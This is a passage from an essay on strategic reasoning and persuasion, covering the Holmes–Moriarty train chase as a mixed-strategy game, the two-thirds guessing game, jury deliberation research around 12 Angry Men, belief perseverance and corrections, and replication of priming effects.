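But if Moriarty is his equal, he can work out that Holmes will get off at Canterbury, and get off there too. If Holmes foresees this, he should stay on the train to the port at Dover. Moriarty can foresee that as well and should go to Dover, which gives Holmes a reason to get off at Canterbury again. Each further round of "he thinks that I think" reverses the last answer, and neither man has a reason to stop at one round rather than the next.

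The economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote about the chase in 1928 and 1935. According to Yasuhiro Sakai, a historian of game theory, Morgenstern found an unsolved puzzle in it. Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published a solution in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the field's founding book.

### A way out of the loop

In their version, Holmes and Moriarty each choose a station without knowing the other's choice. If they get out at the same one, Moriarty kills Holmes. If Holmes reaches Dover alone, he escapes abroad. If he gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover, he is alive but still in England. Carter (1988), in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, a short paper that borrows Conan Doyle's title, gives the values they assigned to these outcomes for Moriarty:

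| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

The game is zero-sum, meaning Holmes loses whatever Moriarty gains. Moriarty therefore tries to maximize his own payoff, while Holmes tries to minimize it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's answer is that each man should choose at random, using probabilities he has worked out beforehand. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Suppose Holmes goes to Dover with probability p. Moriarty's average payoff is then

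going to Dover: 100 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 100p

stopping at Canterbury: −50 × p + 100 × (1 − p) = 100 − 150p

If one of these is larger, a Moriarty who has guessed p will choose that station. Holmes does best to make them equal:

100p = 100 − 150p, so p = 0.4

Holmes should therefore go to Dover with 40% probability and get off at Canterbury with 60% probability. Moriarty's average payoff is then 40 whether he goes to Dover or Canterbury.

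Now let q be the probability that Moriarty goes to Dover. His average payoff is

if Holmes goes to Dover: 100 × q − 50 × (1 − q) = 150q − 50

if Holmes gets off at Canterbury: 0 × q + 100 × (1 − q) = 100 − 100q

These are equal when q is 0.6, and both are then 40, which is the value of the game. Moriarty can guarantee himself an average of at least 40, and Holmes can keep Moriarty's average from going above 40.

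| What happens | Chance |
|---|---|
| Both go to Dover, and Holmes dies | 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% |
| Both stop at Canterbury, and Holmes dies | 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% |
| Moriarty goes to Dover, and Holmes survives at Canterbury | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% |
| Moriarty stops at Canterbury, and Holmes escapes abroad | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% |

Holmes has a 48% chance of dying.

Randomising ends the regress because Moriarty can follow every step of Holmes's reasoning, arrive at the same 60%, and be no better off. He would need to know how the random choice turned out, and he can't learn that by thinking about Holmes. Holmes could choose by glancing at his watch at an unplanned moment and getting off at Canterbury if the second hand is in the first 36 seconds of the minute. Two strategies are in equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing his own while the other keeps to his. Von Neumann had shown in 1928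 that every two-player zero-sum game with a finite number of choices has an equilibrium, as long as the players can randomise.

Tossing a fair coin would be simpler. Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* objects that if both men did so, Holmes would die 50% of the time instead of 48%. But by these payoffs Moriarty would average only 37.5, which is better for Holmes than 40. The problem with the coin is that if Moriarty realised Holmes was tossing one, he would go straight to Dover and average 50.

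If Holmes cared only about surviving the day, he should toss a fair coin, which would keep his risk of dying at 50% whatever Moriarty does. With the 60–40 mixture, his risk is 40% if Moriarty goes to Dover but 60% if Moriarty stops at Canterbury. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's Holmes accepts the higher risk at Canterbury because, if Moriarty stops there, he also has a 40% chance of escaping completely.

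### Is Holmes 48% dead?

In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and Moriarty goes on to Dover. Each makes the choice to which the theory assigns a 60% probability, and Scientific American raises the possibility that Conan Doyle had good instincts. But any of the four outcomes could have come from mixed strategies, so one journey can't show that either man used them. Besides, Holmes tells Watson that he decided by predicting what Moriarty would do.

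Von Neumann and Morgenstern say in a footnote that Conan Doyle "excusably" disregards mixed strategies. They say he found the best solution he could without them by having each man make his most probable choice. But they find Holmes's complete victory somewhat misleading, because the odds favour Moriarty. By their calculation, Holmes is "as good as 48% dead when the train pulls out from Victoria Station".

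Carter calls this footnote extraordinary, because Holmes will end the day either alive or dead and it makes no sense to call him 48% dead. Carter thinks von Neumann and Morgenstern confuse the odds before the journey with the outcome, which shows that they had not yet absorbed their own theory. They also mention Morgenstern's earlier idea that Holmes and Moriarty needn't travel at all, since they could settle in advance which of them would lose, but Carter advises Holmes to insist on playing the game out.

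The remark can be read more kindly, since "as good as" is a figure of speech and "when the train pulls out" refers to a moment before either man has chosen a station. A surgeon can give a patient a 52% chance of surviving an operation while knowing that the patient will either live or die. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also developed a theory of expected utility in the same book to value such gambles, so they probably knew the difference between a gamble and its result. Carter's defence of Conan Doyle is more convincing. Holmes's escape at Canterbury has a 36% chance, which makes it the most likely of the four outcomes, and an author is free to write a story in which it happens. The story is misleading only where Holmes credits his escape to the limits of Moriarty's intelligence.

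### Two-thirds of the average

Economists use a game that needs no randomising to test how far real people follow this kind of reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins.

Economists often call this game the beauty contest, after a 1936 passage by John Maynard Keynes about newspaper competitions. Readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to the reader whose choices came closest to the average preference. A sensible competitor ignores her own taste and picks the faces she expects others to pick, but the others are doing the same. Keynes compared professional investors to these competitors and believed that some of them practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of this reasoning.

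In the number game, a player might start by supposing that the others will choose at random. Their average will be about 50, so she should pick 33. If she thinks the others will also pick 33, she should pick 22, and if she thinks they will pick 22, she should pick 15. This is level-k thinking, in which each player reasons one step further than she thinks her opponents will, and stops after a few steps. A level-0 player picks a number without thinking about the others, and players who pick 33, 22 and 15 are at levels 1, 2 and 3.

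Ideal reasoners would keep going. Two-thirds of an average can't be more than 67, so nobody has a good reason to pick a higher number. If nobody picks one, two-thirds of the average can't be more than 44, and if everybody sees that, it can't be more than 30. The ceiling drops below 1 after twelve rounds of this argument, and continuing it rules out every number except zero.

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, reported on 67 people who played in groups of 15 to 18 for a prize of about $13. In the first round nobody picked zero, and the average was 36.7, which made the best choice about 25. Nearly half the players chose numbers close to 33 or 22, and few chose numbers in between. No more than a tenth took a third step of reasoning or went further, and another tenth picked numbers above 67.

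People might choose 33 and 22 for some other reason, so Nagel also ran the game with half the average instead of two-thirds. The guesses fell and clustered around 25 and 12.5, as they should if people start from 50 and take one or two steps of reasoning.

Each group played four rounds and saw the results after every one. The median guess fell from around 30 in the first round to between 3 and 10 in the fourth, depending on the group. Nagel found little sign that players were learning to think further ahead. The most common choice was still about two steps away from a starting point, which was now the previous round's average.

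People do much the same when they have more time. Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues (1999), in *One, Two, (Three), Infinity*, analysed versions of the game that ran in the *Financial Times*, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* and the German magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. More than 7,500 people took part, according to Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2010), in *Strategic Thinking*. Readers could think for as long as they liked and ask their friends, but their guesses still peaked at the first few steps, with fairly few at zero.

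The *New York Times* ran the game online in 2015. Its headline counted 49,485 readers by the time The Aperiodical's *New York Times puzzle is pure game theory* (2015) described it. In another online version, Wait But Why's *Can You Guess What Other Readers Are Guessing?*, the average was just under 23 and the winning number was 15. The pattern of guesses was very similar in both, and in each some readers chose 69, apparently as a joke. Anyone hoping to win has to allow for such guesses, even though nobody who thinks even one step ahead would make them.

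### Why zero loses

A player who picked zero in the first round of Nagel's experiment would have missed the winning number by about 25, more than somebody who picked 45 without thinking. *Level K Thinking* (Dean, 2017) describes a class at Columbia University where the lowest number allowed was 1, so that was the fully rational answer. More of these students gave the fully rational answer than in Nagel's groups, but the class average was 23.5, so the target was 15.7.

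A few careless players are enough to make zero a poor choice. If 90 people pick zero and ten pick 50, the average is 5 and two-thirds of it is 3.3. One more player who expected this and picked 3 would beat the 90 who picked zero.

The argument for zero works only if every player is rational, they all know this about each other, they all know that they know it, and so on. An ideal reasoner with any experience of people has no reason to assume all this, and would pick a number in the teens or twenties. A player who picks zero and then complains about the other players repeats Spock's mistake with the natives who attacked his shuttle.

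Some of the people who guess 22 may therefore reason all the way to zero but doubt that others will. The two-player game helps to test this, because the lower number always wins. If one player says 30 and the other says 60, the average is 45, and two-thirds of that is 30. Zero can't lose, whatever the opponent chooses. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, report that people choose zero more often with one opponent than with two, but not nearly as often as they would if everybody thought even one step ahead. Doubts about the opponent can't explain the other choices, so many players must have failed to work out the game itself.

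Teo's 2026 survey cites experiments in which language models guessed closer to zero than people had, and one in which people guessed lower when they were playing against models. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues, in *Not Yet* (2026), ran a tournament of another game of this kind, Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides an army between several battlefields. In that tournament, however, people outperformed the models.

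### How many steps people take

A level-2 player assumes that everybody else is at level 1, which is an odd thing to believe about a crowd. In Camerer and colleagues' alternative, the cognitive hierarchy model, each player thinks the others are spread over all the levels below his own. He judges the proportions of those lower levels correctly, but wrongly believes that nobody thinks as far as he does. The share of players who take k steps is

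f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and colleagues estimated it separately in 24 sets of data from the guessing game and got a median of 1.61. Values between 1 and 2 suited nearly a hundred games of various kinds, and they suggest 1.5 as a reasonable guess for a new one. With that average, the model gives these figures for the guessing game:

| Steps | Share of players | Guess in the level-k model | Guess in the cognitive hierarchy model |
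|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33 | 33 |
| 2 | 25% | 22 | 27 |
| 3 | 13% | 15 | 24 |
| 4 or more | 7% | 10 or less | 22 or 23 |

A player who takes two steps in the cognitive hierarchy model thinks 40% of the others are guessing at random and 60% are choosing 33. He expects an average of 40, so he guesses 27. The whole group averages 33.5, near the top of the range of 20 to 35 that Camerer and colleagues give for typical experiments, and the winning number is about 22. The players who take the most steps come closest to it because they allow for everyone who takes fewer. The last few steps help them very little, though, since the fourth changes their guess by only about one.

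The estimates suggest that few investors reason at the fourth and fifth degrees Keynes described. Crawford and colleagues wonder whether he was making "a coy reference to himself" when he mentioned them.

In some games, a few steps of reasoning are enough for players to coordinate well. Camerer and colleagues describe one in which people decide simultaneously whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. They can't communicate, yet the number who enter is very close to the number the market can hold, even the first time they play. The cognitive hierarchy model can explain this, because players who think further ahead make up for the mistakes they expect from the rest.

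### Does each person have a level?

In fiction, thinking ahead is part of a mastermind's character, and he does it equally well whether he is playing cards or planning a murder. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested whether real people are so consistent. They had the same people play four "undercutting" games, presented as payoff tables, and six two-player guessing games, and worked out each person's level in each game. People's levels were moderately stable across the undercutting games. They were not stable across the guessing games, where a player who seemed to think further than another in one game was no more likely to do so in the next.

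The participants also took short tests of strategic reasoning and general intelligence, but the results mostly did not predict their levels. Some people changed their strategy when they faced the opponent with the best test results in the room. Neither their own test results nor their levels predicted who would do this.

Crawford and colleagues, commenting on an early version of the study, suspected that some participants hadn't understood the guessing games. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had got clearer results from these games in 2006, but their players first had to pass a test on how their choices would determine their payoffs. Georganas and colleagues agree that the test probably mattered, but they think it may have prompted people to reason in levels. They see level-k thinking as one of several heuristics, and think the situation affects which one people use. People outside the laboratory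 don't take a test first, though they usually know what they stand to win or lose. Until this is settled, it is safer to use the average of 1.5 steps to describe a group than to describe any individual in it.

### An escape to the north

Crawford and colleagues found a good example of level-k thinking in M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions* (1978). The hero, Ash, has to flee by road either north towards the Himalayas, with winter coming, or south, where it is warm. His mentor, Koda Dad, tells him to ride north because his pursuers "will be sure you will go southward where the climate is kinder". Ash rides north, the pursuers go south, and he escapes.

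To analyse the scene, Crawford and colleagues suppose that catching Ash is worth 2 to the pursuers and costs him 2, and that either side gains 1 by going south, where it is warm. They then work out what each side would do at each level:

| Steps | Ash | Pursuers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | South | South |
| 2 | North | South |
| 3 | North | North |
| 4 | South | North |

If Ash reasons one step, he thinks the pursuers are equally likely to go either way, so he chooses the south because it is warmer. Koda Dad expects the pursuers to reason two steps, predict this choice and follow Ash south. His advice to Ash therefore takes three steps.

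In equilibrium, Ash would go north three-quarters of the time and the pursuers would go south three-quarters of the time, so the novel's outcome would have a probability of 56%. In a level-k model where half of people take one step, 30% take two and 20% take three, the probability is only 40%. Equilibrium fits the outcome better, but in the novel Koda Dad arrives at his advice by taking a few steps from an obvious starting point, as the players in the guessing game do. Crawford and colleagues know of no character who clearly takes more than three steps, and they doubt that any fictional character reasons his way to an equilibrium.

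Holmes reasons no further than Koda Dad. If he thought Moriarty equally likely to be at either station, he would go to Dover under von Neumann and Morgenstern's payoffs, because he might escape abroad from there. If Moriarty expected this, he would go to Dover too. Holmes expects that and gets off at Canterbury, which is his third step. Someone who took three steps in the guessing game would say 15. Only a few people in Nagel's groups went that far.

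### Learning to be unpredictable

Most people find it harder to mix their choices as game theory recommends than to think a step or two ahead. One reason is that the right mixture depends on the opponent's payoffs, which leads to strange advice. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, describes a game from a 2001 study by Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, in which one player wins more by matching the other's choice and the other wins more by not matching. If the first player's prize for one of the two matches becomes several times larger and nothing else changes, he should still choose that option exactly half the time, because his opponent will now mostly avoid it. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96% of the people in his position chose the option with the larger prize. For the same reason, a real Ash would probably be more tempted by the warm road than he should be.

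According to Foster, in other laboratory games that call for mixing, a group's combined choices often come close to the equilibrium proportions even though each player's own choices don't. This helps little in a duel, because an opponent faces one person and can learn her habits.

Foster adds that professional tennis players and footballers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to the right mixture. Researchers can check this without knowing the exact payoffs. If a tennis player wins more points when she serves to the left, she should serve there more often until her opponents adjust and the advantage disappears, so a player with the right mixture will win equally often on both sides. In 2001 Mark Walker and John Wooders found that leading players at Wimbledon and other tournaments passed this test, although they switched sides somewhat too often to be random. In 2003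 Ignacio Palacios-Huerta found that professional footballers were equally successful in penalty kicks whichever side they chose, and that their next choice could not be predicted from their previous ones.

These players have had years of practice at one kind of choice, and they see at once whether it worked. Holmes has no such practice, and he is easier to predict. After Canterbury he says that Moriarty "will again do what I should do", which this time means following Holmes and Watson's luggage to Paris and waiting there for two days. The two men abandon the luggage and go to Switzerland. Nine days after the train chase, Moriarty finds Holmes at the Reichenbach Falls. According to the note Holmes leaves for Watson, Moriarty had ways of keeping himself informed of their movements, so he didn't have to outguess Holmes.

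## Changing one's mind: the courtroom drama and real persuasion

In *12 Angry Men* (1957), a young man is on trial for stabbing his father to death. On the first vote, every juror says "guilty" except one, played by Henry Fonda. He asks the others to talk it over, and in one sitting they change their votes one by one until all twelve acquit.

The prosecution's case looks strong. As Abramson (2007) recounts in *Anger at Angry Jurors*, the son had shouted "I'm going to kill you" at his father that day. He owned an unusual switchblade like the murder weapon and said he had just lost it. An old man testified that he heard the fight and saw the son running downstairs, and a woman testified that she saw the stabbing through the windows of a passing train. The jurors find a weakness in each piece of evidence. Fonda's character has bought an identical knife, which real jurors are not allowed to do.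 The old man limps too badly to have reached his door in time. The woman wears glasses and is unlikely to have worn them in bed.

No juror concludes that the son is innocent, but reasonable doubt is enough to acquit. Under Bayes' rule, though, the jurors should combine the items of evidence as well as criticise each one. Suppose a juror starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the son did it, because of the quarrel, and then hears about the knife and the two witnesses. If each of these three items is ten times as likely when he is guilty as when he is innocent, and they are independent, the odds rise to 250 to 1. If the criticisms cut each factor from ten to four, the odds are still 16 to 1, or a 94% probability of guilt. If they cut each factor to two, the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. Acquittal is easy to defend at 67% but much harder at 94%. The jurors show that each item could be misleading, but they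 never ask how likely it is that all three would mislead them about the same man.

### How often the lone juror wins

At about the time of the film, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel of the University of Chicago were studying real juries. For *The American Jury* (1966), they interviewed jurors in two cities to work out how each jury had split on its first ballot. The majority on that ballot nearly always won, and the minority reversed the result in roughly one case in ten. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a photograph: "it brings out the picture, but the outcome is pre-determined."

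Many later studies used mock juries, in which volunteers deliberate about a case for research. Devine, Clayton and colleagues, who reviewed 45 years of jury research in 2001, also found that the first majority wins about 90% of the time. That average covers majorities of every size. For twelve-person juries that leaned towards conviction, their combined figures are:

| First vote (guilty–not guilty) | Convicted | Acquitted | Could not agree |
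|---|---|---|---|
| 11–1 | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| 10–2 | 11 | 0 | 6 |
| 9–3 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 8–4 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| 7–5 | 2 | 5 | 17 |

None of the 25 juries that started with the same split as the film's ended in acquittal, though with so few juries the true rate could still be as high as about one in nine. The sample of six-person juries is larger and more informative. A lone juror favouring acquittal won in 5 of 164 cases (3%), while two against four won in 72 of 365 (20%). A single ally therefore makes a great difference, and the film's writer seems to have known this. Fonda's character soon calls for a secret ballot and promises to give in if nobody joins him, and an elderly juror does.

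Evidence from real trials is slightly more encouraging for the lone juror. In 2000 and 2001, researchers from the National Center for State Courts surveyed jurors after serious criminal trials in four American cities. Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues report in *The Hung Jury* that a strong majority first voted to convict in 89 of these trials, 11 of which ended in acquittal. They call these 11 "Twelve Angry Men cases", but Abramson points out that they do not define a strong majority. In *A Jury of One*, which analyses the same survey, Waters and Hans (2009) give eight jurors out of twelve as an example, so some of the 11 juries may have started with three or four dissenters rather than one.

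The survey also shows why the first ballot makes discussion look less important than it is. Four in ten jurors said their jury first voted midway through deliberations or later, when some of them had probably already changed their minds.

A jury's majority could win by argument or by pressure. In a 1984 experiment by Garold Stasser and colleagues, which Devine and colleagues describe, two members of the majority on some mock juries argued for the other side. Jurors then changed their votes according to how many arguments they heard for each verdict, and the original split mattered less. Majorities usually win, perhaps because they have more people to think of arguments.

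But some jurors give way without being convinced. Waters and Hans report what 3,497 jurors said they would have decided as a "one-person jury". For 351 of them, the answer differed from their jury's majority. Only 82 of the 351 held out and prevented a verdict, while the other 269 went along. (Some may have misread the question as asking what they thought before the discussion. A dissenter who won everybody over would not appear among the 351 at all.)

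Cohen and Berryessa (2026), in *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online*, tested whether a lone dissenter like Henry Fonda's character in *12 Angry Men* could persuade a jury. They ran seven video juries, each with five students and a trained assistant. If all five students announced the same verdict, the assistant argued for the opposite one. She did this in six juries and persuaded nobody. All six students who had privately chosen "not guilty" beforehand had switched to "guilty" by the end.

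Those six students sat on five juries, but a student disagreed openly in only one. In at least four juries, then, someone who had privately favoured acquittal apparently joined a unanimous "guilty" before the assistant spoke. They may have reconsidered when the experimenter read the case aloud again, or they may not have wanted to stand alone. The experiment was tiny, its discussions lasted 16 minutes at most, and the script allowed the assistant to give in, so it provides little evidence about how a stubborn dissenter would do.

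### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

Under Bayes' rule, confidence that rose because of some evidence should fall back when that evidence turns out to be worthless. In Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates tried to tell genuine suicide notes from fake ones. The experimenters told each of them that she had done well or badly, and later admitted that they had fixed the results in advance. The participants understood this, but those told they had done well still rated their ability higher than those told they had done badly.

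A likely explanation is that people look for reasons while they still believe the result. Someone who is told she is good at the task may recall how often friends confide in her. The memory is true, and she still has it after learning that the result was false. But she looked only for memories that fitted the result, and would have looked for different ones if she had been told she failed. Ross and colleagues found that the mistaken self-ratings generally disappeared when the experimenters also explained how false impressions can persist.

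When a judge tells jurors to disregard evidence, the judge is asking them to do what these students found difficult. Devine and colleagues found four studies that tested such instructions with juries that deliberated. Jurors made some use of the forbidden evidence, though its effect on verdicts was unclear.

### The same evidence, opposite conclusions

People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. For *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates who either supported or opposed capital punishment. Each read two supposed studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it does not. Both groups thought the study that supported their view was more convincing, and both said they now held that view more strongly.

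Two ideal reasoners can read the same thing and move in opposite directions if they trust the source differently, so neither group was necessarily biased. Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 50% chance that a bank is safe, and then a finance minister announces that it is.

| | Chance of the announcement if the bank is safe | Chance of the announcement if it is not | Belief that the bank is safe, after hearing it |
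|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| Ben | 20% | 60% | 25% |

Ann thinks ministers mostly tell the truth. Ben thinks they rarely mention a bank unless it is in trouble. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, so their disagreement alone can't show that either is biased. We would also need to know whether they had good reasons for their opinions of ministers.

An ideal reasoner may think less of a study because of its result. Suppose any study has a 50% chance of being sound, and that sound studies are right 90% of the time and unsound ones 50% of the time. A reader who is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder reads a study that finds it doesn't. She should lower her estimate of the chance that the study is sound from 50% to 34%, while a reader who was only 20% sure of deterrence should raise it to 60%. But the first reader should also lower her belief in deterrence, from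 80% to 63%. A second study with the opposite result would take her back to 80%, and on these assumptions anyone who reads one study from each side should end up where they started.

Becoming more extreme therefore needs a further explanation, such as Ann and Ben's different kinds of trust. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that such results are consistent with people evaluating the evidence without bias. But simple trust in one research method can't explain the 1979 result, because Lord and colleagues varied which method supported deterrence.

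The result is also less general than its fame suggests. A 1996 follow-up, *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate people extreme. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found that participants often judged essays in a biased way and reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment. Such reports are weak evidence, because people may misremember what they thought before.

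Psychologists call the wider habit myside bias. It means seeking evidence, judging it and testing hypotheses in ways that favour one's own opinions. In one experiment by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, about 78% of American students wanted to ban a dangerous German car from American roads. When other students read that the dangerous car was American, only about 51% thought Germany should ban it.

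Stanovich, West and Toplak report in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence. Much of the evidence comes from university students, who vary less in intelligence than the general population, so the relation may be somewhat stronger outside that group. Still, a high score on an intelligence test is a poor reason to expect fairness. The film is consistent with this, since Abramson describes its most intellectual juror as one of the blindest.

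### Do corrections work, and do they last?

The backfire effect once made persuasion look almost hopeless. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested more than 10,000 people on 52 topics and did not find the effect. According to an account Collins quotes in *Is there a “backfire effect”?*, their participants gave somewhat more weight to corrections that suited them but did not move away from the facts. Nyhan and Reifler accepted this and joined Wood and Porter in a new study.

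Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, writes that researchers and journalists had exaggerated the backfire effect, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. Corrections work best when they explain in detail why a claim is false, according to the American Psychological Association's consensus statement *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*.

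In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested something closer to what Fonda's character does. People explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a language model responded to their particular reasons. Their belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the model tried to persuade people without counterevidence, and the effect disappeared.

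The conversation itself seems to matter less than one might think. In an experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), participants' average belief in their chosen conspiracy theory was about 81 on a 0-to-100 scale. Even if we assume everyone who dropped out was unmoved, a full dialogue lowered belief by 12.5 points compared with a control group, and a single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered it by 10.3.

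The effects of corrections tend to fade, though not completely. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), people who had a tailored dialogue about a misconception in psychology believed it less ten days later than people who had read a textbook passage. After two months the two groups no longer clearly differed, but both still believed the misconception less than a control group did. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* similarly found that belief in false headlines rose again after a correction but stayed below that of people who had seen no correction. The gains lasted best when the correction stated both the false detail and the true one.

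There is less evidence that correcting one belief improves a person's thinking about others. The dialogue about psychology did not change people's other misconceptions. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* found no lasting improvement in people's ability to tell true claims from false ones on their own. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) reported a slightly more hopeful result. A month after a dialogue, participants scored 3.3 points lower than a control group on a 100-point measure of general belief in conspiracy theories, but the true difference could be close to zero. Jurors have an easier task because their new opinion only has to last until the verdict.

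### Reasoning as a way of arguing

Mercier and Sperber (2011) argue in *Why do humans reason?* that reasoning evolved mainly for producing arguments to persuade others and for judging the arguments others produce. People depend on what they tell each other, so listeners need protection from false information and speakers need a way to convince careful listeners. A speaker who wants to persuade looks for points on her own side and can leave the objections to her opponent, who is motivated to find them. On this view, myside bias does little harm in a discussion between people who disagree, but it causes trouble when someone reasons alone, with nobody to object.

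The theory predicts that people should reason better in groups, and they do on Wason's four-card puzzle. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil found that 9% of individual students solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. The gains were smaller in later experiments, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%.

Many of the successful groups must have reached the answer by combining partial insights or eliminating each other's mistakes, rather than by copying their best member. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, only 38% of groups of five and 43% of groups of six will contain at least one such person.

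This looks very different from a jury, where one dissenter almost never wins. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin attributed the difference to how easily someone can demonstrate the right answer. In the card puzzle, a student can point out that nothing behind the 4 could break the rule, and the others can see that she is right. Jurors have no such way to show whether the son did it, so the size of the majority matters more.

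Massolo and Traversi, in *Comparing Individual and Collective Performance in Deductive Reasoning across Content Types* (2025), tested this idea on Argentine students, who had to decide whether conclusions followed logically from their premises. On factual subjects, accuracy rose from 71% alone to 78% in groups. When the conclusions were for or against abortion, it rose from 67% to 77%. A model in which one correct member is enough for the group to answer correctly fitted the factual problems best, while a model in which the majority decides fitted the abortion problems better.

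These gains are much smaller than on the card puzzle. On the factual problems, when only one member had been right beforehand, the group got the answer right 27% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so some of those members had probably guessed and had no argument to offer. Groups also did slightly worse than individuals, 44% against 51%, on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, where nobody has a reason to object if everyone finds the conclusion plausible.

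Better results in groups don't prove that arguing caused them, much less that reasoning evolved for arguing. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* replaced discussion of the card puzzle with competitive auctions and found equally impressive learning. The paper attributes this learning to pooled information and feedback from winning or losing money. Mercier and Sperber also built their theory partly by reinterpreting existing results, and explaining known results supports a theory less than predicting new ones.

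Other critics point out that people also give reasons for purposes such as showing which group they belong to. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reply that people may do this even if it didn't shape how reasoning evolved. That is possible but hard to test, and someone who thinks reasoning evolved for solitary use could say the same about arguing.

Discussion can also make a group worse. Sunstein (2007) writes in *Group Polarization and 12 Angry Men* that groups typically end up more extreme in the direction they already leaned, through a mixture of shared information and peer pressure. Devine and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which mock jurors had read damaging publicity about the defendant. Deliberation almost removed the resulting bias when the prosecution's case was weak, but increased it when the case was fairly strong.

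So the lone genius is a poor model for finding one's own mistakes, which is easier with somebody else who wants to find them, but a better model for having ideas, since a group can only accept a good argument after somebody has thought of it. People can also use what they learn from a discussion when they reason alone. When Massolo and Traversi's students worked individually on the abortion problems again, they got 73% right, up from 67% before the discussion.

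Fonda's character is less of a lone genius than he first appears. Hans (2007) notes in *Deliberation and Dissent* that the jurors' different perspectives contribute a good deal to their fact-finding. A juror who grew up around knife fights explains that an experienced fighter would have held the switchblade differently. The elderly juror notices marks on the woman's nose that Fonda's character missed during the same testimony, and from these the others work out that she wears glasses.

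## How large the gap is: disputes over the standard and the experiments

People in psychology experiments look like poor thinkers compared with Sherlock Holmes or an ideal reasoner. An answer marked wrong counts against them only if other laboratories get the same result, the answer really is wrong, and a human mind could have found a better one. Researchers have disputed whether the experiments meet each of these conditions.

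### Effects that came back and effects that didn't

Psychologists often measure an effect by Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If d is 0, the averages are equal. If d is 0.6, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one about 66% of the time, and if d is 2.4, about 96%.

In 2014 Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, reported on 13 effects that they had tested again with 6,344 people in 36 separate samples. Six of them bear on reasoning or on popular accounts of it:

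| Effect | What differed between the groups | Original d | New d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | A number far too high or far too low, shown before people estimated a quantity | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| Gambler's fallacy | A man seen rolling three sixes, or two sixes and a three, before people guessed how long he had been rolling | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Framing | The disease problem, described in lives saved or in deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 |
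| Sunk cost | A ticket for a football match on a freezing day, either paid for or free | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Flag priming | Photographs with or without American flags, shown before political questions | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money priming | A faint picture of banknotes, or a blur, behind the questions | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The first four effects replicated. The original anchoring study had a different design, so we can't tell whether that effect has grown, but it is certainly large. The results depended far more on which effect the researchers were testing than on who took part. They were similar for Americans and foreigners, and for people tested in laboratories and online.

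The last two effects, which did not replicate, are both examples of social priming, the supposed power of a passing cue to change what people think or do. Eugene Caruso, who led the original money study, said in Scientific American's *Dozens of Labs Respond to Call to Bolster Reliability of Psychology Research* that researchers should "update our beliefs" in light of the failure, as someone following Bayes' rule would.

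Other priming studies have done no better. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 attempts to repeat such experiments closely. One of the best-known findings was that people did 13% better at a trivia quiz after seeing the word "professor" than after seeing "soccer hooligans". When a team included one of the original authors, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded, with an average d of 0.40. When it didn't, none of 52 succeeded, and the average d was 0.002. If priming had no effect at all, we would expect about one of those 52 to succeed by luck. Defenders of priming say that it may depend on conditions outsiders don't know how to reproduce. But an effect that only its discoverers can produce would tell us little about how people behave in general. (Kahneman later admitted that he had trusted such studies too much.)

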